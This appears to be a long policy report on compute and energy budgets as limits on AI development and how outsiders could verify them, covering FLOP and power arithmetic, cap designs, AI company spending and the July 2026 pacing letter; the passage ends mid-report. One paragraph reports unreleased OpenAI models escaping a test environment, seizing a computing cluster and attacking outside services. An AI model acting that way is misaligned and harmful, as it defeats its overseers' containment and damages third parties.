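# Compute and energy budgets as limits on AI development, and whether regulators can verify them

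## What compute and energy budgets are and why outsiders want to check them

Companies develop large AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at a time, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. The chips do two main kinds of work. In training, they adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. In the AI field, "compute" means both this work and the capacity to do it. Chips and electricity are scarce and expensive, so a company has to plan how much of each to obtain and what to use them for. Those plans are its compute budget and its energy budget.

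Since the summer of 2026, several researchers have proposed ceilings on these budgets to control how fast AI becomes more capable. A ceiling is of little use to a regulator, rival company or foreign government that cannot tell whether an AI company keeps to it. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, and the operator is the company that runs the chips.

### Units of computing and of electricity

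The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for both.

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Its older name is GPU-hour, because AI chips grew out of graphics processors. It is the easier unit to log because it needs only a clock and a count of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited company reports based on this unit, with a database that records each job's GPU-hours, chip type, user and kind of work. The unit's weakness is that an hour on one type of chip is a different amount of computing from an hour on another, and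 the paper's mock-up database lists Nvidia's GB200 and H100 beside Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2. Analysts therefore convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

A chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so it never runs at its peak speed for long. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves.

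A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount a site uses when it draws one megawatt for one hour. Some of that electricity never reaches a chip, because fans, pumps and chillers use part of it, and transformers and power supplies lose another part as heat. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness, the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for cooling and power delivery.

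### A worked conversion

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation.

- Nvidia's specification puts the peak speed of one H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Call it 10^15 FLOP/s.
- 100,000 chips then have a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s.
- At 40% utilisation they achieve 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, or about 2.6 million.
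- Speed multiplied by time gives 4 × 10^19 × 2.6 × 10^6, or about 10^26 FLOP.

The same month comes to 72 million chip-hours. Utilisation is the least certain figure. At 30% the total falls to about 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10^26, so someone who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can only estimate the total roughly. The number format also matters, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

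Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 MW. The servers that hold the chips also power processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which raises the total to about 128 MW. With an assumed overhead ratio of 1.2, the site draws about 153 MW. Over 720 hours it uses about 110,000 MWh, roughly what ten thousand American homes use in a year. These figures are based on maximum ratings, and a real run would draw somewhat less. The figure for the whole site is more than twice the figure for the chips alone, so a limit in megawatts has to state whether it covers the chips, the servers or the whole site.

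Half as many chips running for twice as long, or 50,000 chips over 60 days, would perform the same 10^26 FLOP and use the same energy at half the power. A limit on power would therefore make this training run take longer, while a limit on energy would cap its total computation.

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a rare indication of how 10^26 FLOP compares with current training runs. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had each taken less than this to train, in many cases far less, and that this held even for models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The month of computing described above would thus have been enough for any one of those training runs.

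### Four kinds of ceiling

A cap on a single training run limits the FLOP used to train one model. Some laws already use this type of threshold to decide which models they cover. Going by McCandlish's remark, a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Such a cap also leaves out the experiments that come before the run, unless its drafters include them.

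A cap on total capacity limits the combined computing power of the chips a company controls, measured in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI down, lists compute supply among the possible targets of regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Such a cap applies to every use of the chips, including uses nobody objects to.

The third kind addresses that bluntness by capping the share of compute that goes to one use. How a company divides its compute among uses is called its compute allocation. Most proposals of this kind target capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, and would move compute from it to safety research or to external inference, which means running finished models for customers. In an invented example from Larsen and Dean's (2026) summary of their scheme, capabilities research falls from 64% of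 a company's compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The AI Futures Project instead proposes minimum shares, perhaps 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Under a percentage cap, though, the amount of compute for capabilities research can still grow. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example expanded its fleet to about 3.4 times its original size, 19% of the new fleet would provide as much compute for capabilities research as 64% did before.

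A ceiling on electricity limits power, in megawatts, or energy, in megawatt-hours. Its big advantage is that a verifier can measure electricity without understanding what happens on the chips. But newer chips do more computing per megawatt-hour, so a fixed limit permits more FLOP every year. It also restricts a hospital's use of a finished model in the same way as the training of a new one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly argues that a recently proposed ban on AI data centres would slow AI research but also deny society new AI resources for other problems.

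### Physical limits, management budgets and promises

Some of these numbers are physical limits on a company, and others are budgets set by its managers. A site with a 153 MW grid connection cannot run many more than 100,000 H100s until someone builds another substation or installs more efficient chips. Within that physical limit, managers budget computing time for each training run, such as a month on the whole cluster or on half of it. They can change this budget at any time without telling anyone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement of one such management decision, Anthropic's delay of a training run from November 2026 to January.

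A promise to outsiders is a budget that the company has told others it will keep. Verification applies only to this kind of budget, because only here can a company's actions differ from what it has stated. Physical limits still help the verifier. A company with chips for 10^26 FLOP a month cannot secretly have done ten times that in a month, so a reliable count of its chips limits how much compute it can underreport.

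### The letter of July 2026

The subject became urgent on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories were a small but senior part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, cites Andrew Trask's estimate, based on early signatures and LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

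The signers argue that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option of slowing development to gain time, but every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

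An incident that same month strengthened the case for the request. IFP recounts that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace, this incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors.

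The letter does not mention chips, FLOP or electricity. It asks for tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) correctly reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but many people read it as a call for a slowdown now. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), published the same day, described the signers as urging the government to slow AI development. In a letter that thezvi reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders called the proposed mechanism "a pause button" and demanded that the companies press it.

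### What "pacing" means

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean intervening to delay the development of AI of a given capability level, and this report does the same. The delay could be a week or ten years, and people who favour pacing disagree about how long it should be.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". IFP calls the term vague and offers a conditional version, which would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, if a company crossed one, shift resources from that research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. Amodei wants speed limits in law, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian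 states must not develop advanced AI first and the benefits are great. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

There are also arguments against having such budgets at all. Slower progress could delay cures and reduce economic growth, drawbacks that IFP acknowledges even though it recommends preparation. IFP also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse, and some critics of the letter thought it laid the groundwork for international tyranny. Readers who expect AI to improve only gradually would see little benefit to justify these drawbacks, so much of the dispute depends on how fast people expect AI to improve.

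Not everyone who wants a slowdown agrees that it has to wait for verification. The usual reasoning is that no company can realistically slow down alone, as signers acknowledge in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company would then need evidence that its rivals are slowing down too. In remarks that thezvi quotes, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues instead that the danger is now great enough to make stopping rational for a single company, and that one company's stop makes the next one easier. Even if Irving is right about the incentives, a company that stopped would still have to convince the others that it had.

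### Why compute

One could pace AI without counting compute. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

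Compute is a crude measure of the risks people worry about. The AI Futures Project concedes that the pace of progress is itself only a proxy for risk, and that a good assessment of risk would be a better basis for regulation. But compute is a quantity, so a limit on it applies to all companies alike, and an official who ignores a violation is easier to catch than one who skews a judgement about risk.

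Lifland makes a stronger claim, that nearly every form of pacing short of switching the chips off depends on verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it allocates its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. Even if a rule only requires a company to install certain safeguards before it trains a large model, the auditor must know that no such training is under way on undisclosed chips. Lifland rates his confidence in these arguments as medium, and he is arguing for his own group's proposal. The point about undisclosed chips seems right for any rule that forbids an activity, but it has less force for a rule about models already on sale, which outsiders can test directly.

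Outsiders currently lack even the simplest of these numbers. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks companies to publish how much compute they used to train each model, a figure they already have and could release at once. McCandlish's statement gave an upper bound for most of one company's models in one year.

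## How AI companies set and divide their budgets for computing and power

Most AI companies keep their compute budgets secret, but those that sell shares to the public must disclose part of their spending. Anthropic filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing a week later. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Outsiders can use these filings, some leaked accounts and a few interviews with executives to trace how a budget is set and divided. A company buys capacity a year or more ahead, splits it between customers and research, divides the research share among teams, and uses a scheduling program to determine which job runs next.

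### Buying capacity ahead

Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so its costs for the coming year are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are filled. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of usage, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

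The size of Anthropic's commitment depends on what is counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, taken from the October filing. The November amendment gives $895.4 billion because it also counts short-term deals and leases that have not yet begun. About half of that amount falls due after 2030. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

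The near-term figure is more informative. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor-research company, $69.8 billion falls due under Anthropic's existing contracts in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company's compute and infrastructure expense in the quarter that ended that day was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. Payments due in a period do not exactly match the expenses recorded for it, but the contracts seem to provide for a large further increase in spending without any new decision by the company.

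AI companies get computing power from a small number of suppliers, some of which are also their rivals. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models, and it warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. It has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each workload to the most suitable provider and type of chip, so that it depends less on any one supplier. It has also begun leasing equipment in data centres that partners will build and run for it. OpenAI has depended more on a single supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites leaked audited accounts for 2025 in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft.

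Forecasts made 18 months ahead are often wrong, but a rich company that runs short of compute can buy more within a few months at a high price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term compute at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported that compute costs rose 77% from the previous quarter, to 58% of revenue, while revenue rose 47%. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because of the short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

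OpenAI plans to spend on a similar scale. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

### Customers against research

In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investment analysts how the company allocates new chips. They go first to Microsoft's own paid products, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to research and product development. Azure, the cloud business that rents computing to other firms, gets the remainder. Hood said Azure's growth rate that quarter would have been above 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous half-year, so Microsoft gave up immediate revenue by using some of them elsewhere.

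Brockman told the podcaster Matthew Berman in October 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Fidji Simo, then in charge of products, decided the overall split of compute between research and products. Google also has to supply its cloud division, which it says gets about half of its machine-learning compute. That division serves outside customers as well as businesses that pay for Google's own Gemini models.

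The division can also change within a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in early 2025 that all of its inference servers answer users during the day, and that it moves some of them to research and training at night, when traffic falls. Over the day it documented, the service used 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average, each with eight chips. When a company works this way, any single figure for its compute allocation is an average over a period the company chooses.

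Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute budget in 2024 and has done the same for three other companies. The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares the cost of the training runs behind released models with the rest of a company's spending on research and training compute.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving customers | Final training runs as a share of research and training compute |
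|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The percentages cover spending from October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and from July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai.

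These figures vary considerably in quality. The Chinese spending figures come from stock-exchange filings. OpenAI's come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and journalists later reported, so the final quarter of that year is a projection. They also exclude Microsoft's computing for running OpenAI's models in its own products. The $5 billion total is partly a guess, because OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts and charged $1 billion of it to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion, then added $3 billion of training compute. A three-year schedule would have made the total $6 billion.

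Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. A news report gave the $4.1 billion for training, and the $2.7 billion follows from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic's filing now allows a partial check, because it shows that the company spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. If the press figures are right, the full year came to $6.8 billion, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the $2.0 billion of the third quarter of 2025 and the roughly $3.4 billion of the first quarter of 2026. The total therefore looks sound, but this check doesn't confirm how Anthropic divided it.

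Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The filing gives a total of $18.8 billion for the first nine months. Journalists have emphasized the ratio of revenue to compute spending, which was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third. Sacra rightly warns against reading this ratio as a profit margin on serving customers, because the spending includes research. Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that Anthropic did not report how much text its models processed for customers, or how much of its contracted capacity is delivered and in use. Both figures are needed to know how the company allocates its compute.

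Spending on an activity can also rise while its share of the budget falls, if the total is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, research and training took nearly three-quarters. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports, which implies about $8 billion for research and training, over 50% more than in 2024.

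### How much goes to the final training run

The low percentages in the table's last column matter for anyone who writes limits on training runs, so it is worth seeing how Denain and Wu reached them. They converted the FLOP of each released model into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP on H800s needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. But the two authors let utilisation vary between roughly 15% and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

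OpenAI's largest single item was GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the size of the cluster, assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The run cost about $130 million if every assumption is at its low end and $1.2 billion if every one is at its high end. Either combination is unlikely, and the central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs together is about $500 million. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere would hold even if the estimate were far off.

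MiniMax's 22.6% is less certain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure drops to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

Denain and Wu measured spending, and they acknowledge that experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail, researchers debug, and machines sit idle. A final run that takes 10% of the money may therefore perform more than 10% of the arithmetic, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

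The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text and problems that models generate for training other models) and models that the company never releases. DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, covers only the official training run of DeepSeek-V3. The company stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many newspapers reported it as the cost of building the model.

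### Who gets chips inside the research department

In the same interview, Brockman said that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of research, Mark Chen, divided the chips allotted to research among projects. A small operations team then found the hardware, supplying new projects with chips from several older projects that were winding down. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because so many of the proposals were good and people cared so much about whether they got their compute.

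Chen told the journalist Ashlee Vance in December 2025 that he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects every month or two, and that OpenAI allocated compute according to the ranking. He also said that more of the compute went to exploring new methods than to training the models OpenAI released, which agrees with Epoch AI's outside estimate. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

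These accounts are plausible, but they all come from executives at one company who had reasons to stress how scarce chips were while they raised money to buy more. The research allocation is a ranking that two people revise every month or two. A ceiling on capabilities research would therefore have to constrain a process that its managers designed to move chips quickly.

AI companies' researchers also use finished models in their work, which takes compute. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent 40 H100s for a full day. OpenAI's own cost must be lower, since list prices include its margin. This use is inference, but its purpose is to build the next model, so a compute allocation has to separate it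 from external inference by who is using the model and what for.

### The queue

Below the managers, a program called a scheduler decides when each job starts. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) describes how Meta ran two research clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A job's place in the queue depended on several factors, including its project's allocation and how long the job had waited. A more important job could push out a less important one only after the latter had run for two hours. No job could run for longer than seven days without going back into the queue.

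A large training job has to start on all its chips at once, because each chip needs results from the others at every step. The scheduler therefore has to clear a block of machines, and some of them stand idle until the last ones are free. Jobs stopped to make room restart from their last saved copy and repeat the work done since. This idle time and repeated work partly explain why experiments achieve lower utilisation.

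More than 90% of Meta's jobs each used less than one eight-chip server, and together they took less than 10% of the chip time. Most of researchers' daily work uses little compute, and a few hundred large jobs can matter more to a compute budget than a hundred thousand small ones.

### What a grid connection allows

All this computing needs electricity, and a data centre can draw only as much from the grid as its connection allows. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a shortage of powered buildings close enough to the grid, which left him with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

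Newer chips can give a site more computing power on the same electrical connection. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, the 153 MW site that supports 100,000 H100s delivers about 127 MW to its servers. Nvidia rates its later eight-chip server, the DGX B200, at about 14.3 kilowatts, so the site could instead hold roughly 71,000 B200 chips. Each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which would give the site the computing power of some 160,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet shows the same pattern. Its power capacity rose nine- or tenfold, from 0.2 gigawatts (200 MW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about seventeenfold over the same period, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. Epoch AI calculated these figures from the power figures and chip specifications, so the faster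 growth in computing power rests on an assumption about which chips OpenAI installed and is not an independent measurement.

Operators also get more computing from a fixed power connection by capping the power each chip can draw. A capped chip lowers its clock speed to stay below the limit. Power falls faster than speed, because a slower chip also needs less voltage. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that capping their chips cut the energy for a task by 12% to 15% and made it take about 3% longer. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed installing 30% more servers for answering users than the power supply could support at full load. These servers seldom all peak together, and caps would limit their power use when they do. Training clusters leave much less room for extra servers, since all their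 chips work hard at the same time.

A company that cannot get enough power from the grid can generate its own. xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought dozens of gas turbines to its Memphis site in 2024 because the local grid could not initially supply as much power as the company wanted.

### From a carbon budget to an hourly limit

Unlike the fixed maximum set by a grid connection, the amount of power a carbon budget allows varies during the day, because the emissions from a megawatt-hour depend on which power stations are running. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović et al., 2021) describes a system Google built to turn this variation into hourly limits on computing.

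Google's system sets hourly computing limits for each cluster of machines a day ahead. It takes an hourly forecast of the grid's carbon intensity, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, and forecasts how much computing the cluster will have to do. Google divides that work into two types. Search, maps and rented cloud machines have to respond at once, while flexible jobs, such as processing videos or some machine learning, can wait as long as they finish within the day. An optimisation program then chooses the hourly limits that minimise a weighted sum of emissions and peak power while leaving room for the day's flexible work. Google calls the resulting 24 numbers a virtual capacity curve. The scheduler treats each number as the cluster's real size for that hour and keeps flexible jobs above the limit in the queue.

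In an invented example, a cluster can draw at most 10 MW. Urgent work takes a constant 6 MW, and flexible work needs 48 MWh over the day. For 12 hours the grid emits 500 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, and for the other 12 it emits 200 kg.

- If the flexible work runs evenly, at 2 MW all day, the cluster emits 67.2 tonnes.
- If all of it runs in the cleaner hours, at 4 MW, the cluster emits 60 tonnes, or 11% less.
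- The hourly limits are therefore 6 MW in the dirtier hours and 10 MW in the cleaner ones.
- At the 1.53 kilowatts per H100 of the earlier example, that means about 3,900 chips in the dirtier hours and 6,500 in the cleaner ones.

If managers set a hard carbon budget of 55 tonnes a day, moving work around is not enough to meet it. The cluster has to cut another 5 tonnes, which at 200 kg per MWh means leaving 25 MWh of flexible work undone, slightly more than half. The carbon budget limits the total amount of computing only at this point. Google's system never reaches it, because its designers required the system to preserve the day's total computing.

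Its measured effect was also modest, with power use falling by 1% to 2% in the hours of highest carbon intensity. That is much less than in the example, mainly because real clusters have less flexible work, less spare capacity and uncertain forecasts. The trial also predates today's large AI clusters. A training run that occupies every chip for months leaves no quiet hours to shift work into. Pausing it for the evening delays its completion and leaves very expensive chips idle.

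### Using less when the grid asks

The same system lets a data centre cut its power use when the grid is short of electricity, a service known as demand response. In 2023 Google described pilots in which a utility warned it of a coming shortage and Google set hourly limits on non-urgent computing at the nearby data centre. In 2024, in a trial with a utility in Omaha, Google reduced its machine-learning load during three grid events. After that trial, in August 2025, it announced agreements with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, that for the first time covered machine-learning work specifically.

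*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a 2025 test of such a cut in Phoenix, in which software from the start-up Emerald AI lowered the power use of a 256-chip AI cluster by 25% for three hours. Users had labelled each job with the slowdown it could tolerate, from none to half speed. The software slowed or paused jobs accordingly, and every job stayed within its limit. The cluster was far smaller than a commercial site, and the experimenters chose the mix of jobs.

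Companies have a strong motive to agree to these cuts. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimates that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new users gave up an average of 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours a year at full power. That is a small loss for an AI developer that might otherwise wait years for a connection. Demand response therefore limits compute for a few hours but probably increases it over the year by speeding up connections.

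### Whether carbon targets have held AI back

In 2020 Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Google has aimed to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030. If these targets had worked as budgets, the companies would have had to build fewer data centres, or build them more slowly, when AI demand rose sharply.

Emissions at Google and Microsoft have risen despite their climate targets, and neither company announced that it would train fewer models in response. Google reported that its 2024 emissions, on the measure it uses for its target, were 51% above the 2019 level. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Microsoft's 2025 sustainability report put its emissions 23.4% above the 2020 level and its energy use 168% above. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI had made the company's carbon "moonshot" about five times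 as distant.

The targets did affect where the electricity came from. Google's emissions from powering its data centres fell by 12% in 2024 even though the centres used more electricity, largely because it bought more clean power. Both companies have signed contracts with nuclear developers, and emissions might well have grown faster without the targets. The targets seem to have worked as purchasing policies, but they have had no visible effect as limits on computing. Anyone who proposes an energy or carbon ceiling that a company administers for itself should take this record into account.

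### Which limits bind, and what researchers do about them

Over a few weeks, AI companies are limited by the chips they have already installed and the power they have already connected. Over a year, they have been able to raise nearly all their limits. Sacra reports that Anthropic paid a premium for $5 billion of extra compute in one quarter and still ended the quarter with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI tripled its power capacity two years in a row. Such companies can outbid smaller users for some time yet, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour in early 2026. But as their share of the world's chips grows, they will depend more directly on how fast chipmakers and power companies can expand. Money could also become tighter if customer spending stops growing every quarter, because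 the companies will still have to pay for compute.

Because of those fixed payments, it matters what a regulator caps. If a regulator capped a company's total capacity, the company would go on paying for chips it could not switch on. If the cap applied only to capabilities research, the company could offer the freed chips to customers. It would probably find buyers in a quarter like Anthropic's last one, when compute was so short that Anthropic paid a premium for it, but it might not in a slump.

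Scarce compute also changes what researchers try. They usually run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the finished model's loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. This works when a method improves smoothly with scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help more as training runs grow. A team that can run only small experiments may discard such an idea because it looks mediocre at that scale.

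Developers with little compute have more reason to risk untested methods that could make their models more efficient. A company whose main training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars will hesitate to include a new method that might ruin the run. DeepSeek, with far fewer chips than its American rivals, developed a way to compress the working memory a model needs as it reads, which made its models much cheaper to run. Smaller developers also copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI guesses that training on these outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but admits that the evidence is patchy. Smaller developers still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai can study what the leaders have already done, yet they spent over three-quarters of their research and training compute on something other than final training runs.

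## Estimating how far a ceiling would slow AI development

Experiments use much of a developer's compute, so a ceiling on capabilities research would leave researchers with fewer chips than they want. The size of the slowdown depends on how far researchers' time and ideas can make up for the missing compute, for example through smaller or better-chosen experiments. This substitution matters more as AI systems take over research work, because a company may soon have far more research labour than people alone could supply.

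### Complements and substitutes

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money raises its compute per researcher by about 2%. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are strict complements, like taxis and taxi drivers. More of one is useless without more of the other, so the company keeps the same ratio whatever the prices.

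Suppose a ceiling cuts a company's experiment compute by 70%. If compute and labour are strict complements, progress also falls by 70%, since the researchers can run only 30% of the experiments they need. If progress varies with the square root of compute, it falls to √0.3, or about 55%, of its former rate, a 45% loss. The square-root rule corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one, with equal weight on compute and labour.

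For other elasticities, the standard formula is

research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), with r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

Both inputs equal 1 before the ceiling, and compute then falls to 0.3. The table assumes that progress is proportional to research effort.

| Elasticity | Rate of progress with the same labour | Rate with ten times the labour | Labour needed to regain the old rate |
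|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 30% | 30% | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 46% | 58% | no amount is enough |
| 1 (square-root rule) | 55% | 173% | 3.3 times |
| 2.58 | 61% | 386% | 2.0 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of two with the same labour, and by a factor of almost 13 with ten times the labour. When the elasticity is below one, the remaining compute limits the rate of progress no matter how many researchers there are. In the second row, that limit is 60% of the old rate. A ceiling on capabilities research would also restrict the chips that run automated researchers. But better software lets the same chips run more of them, so research labour could keep growing under the ceiling.

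### Two estimates from the same spending

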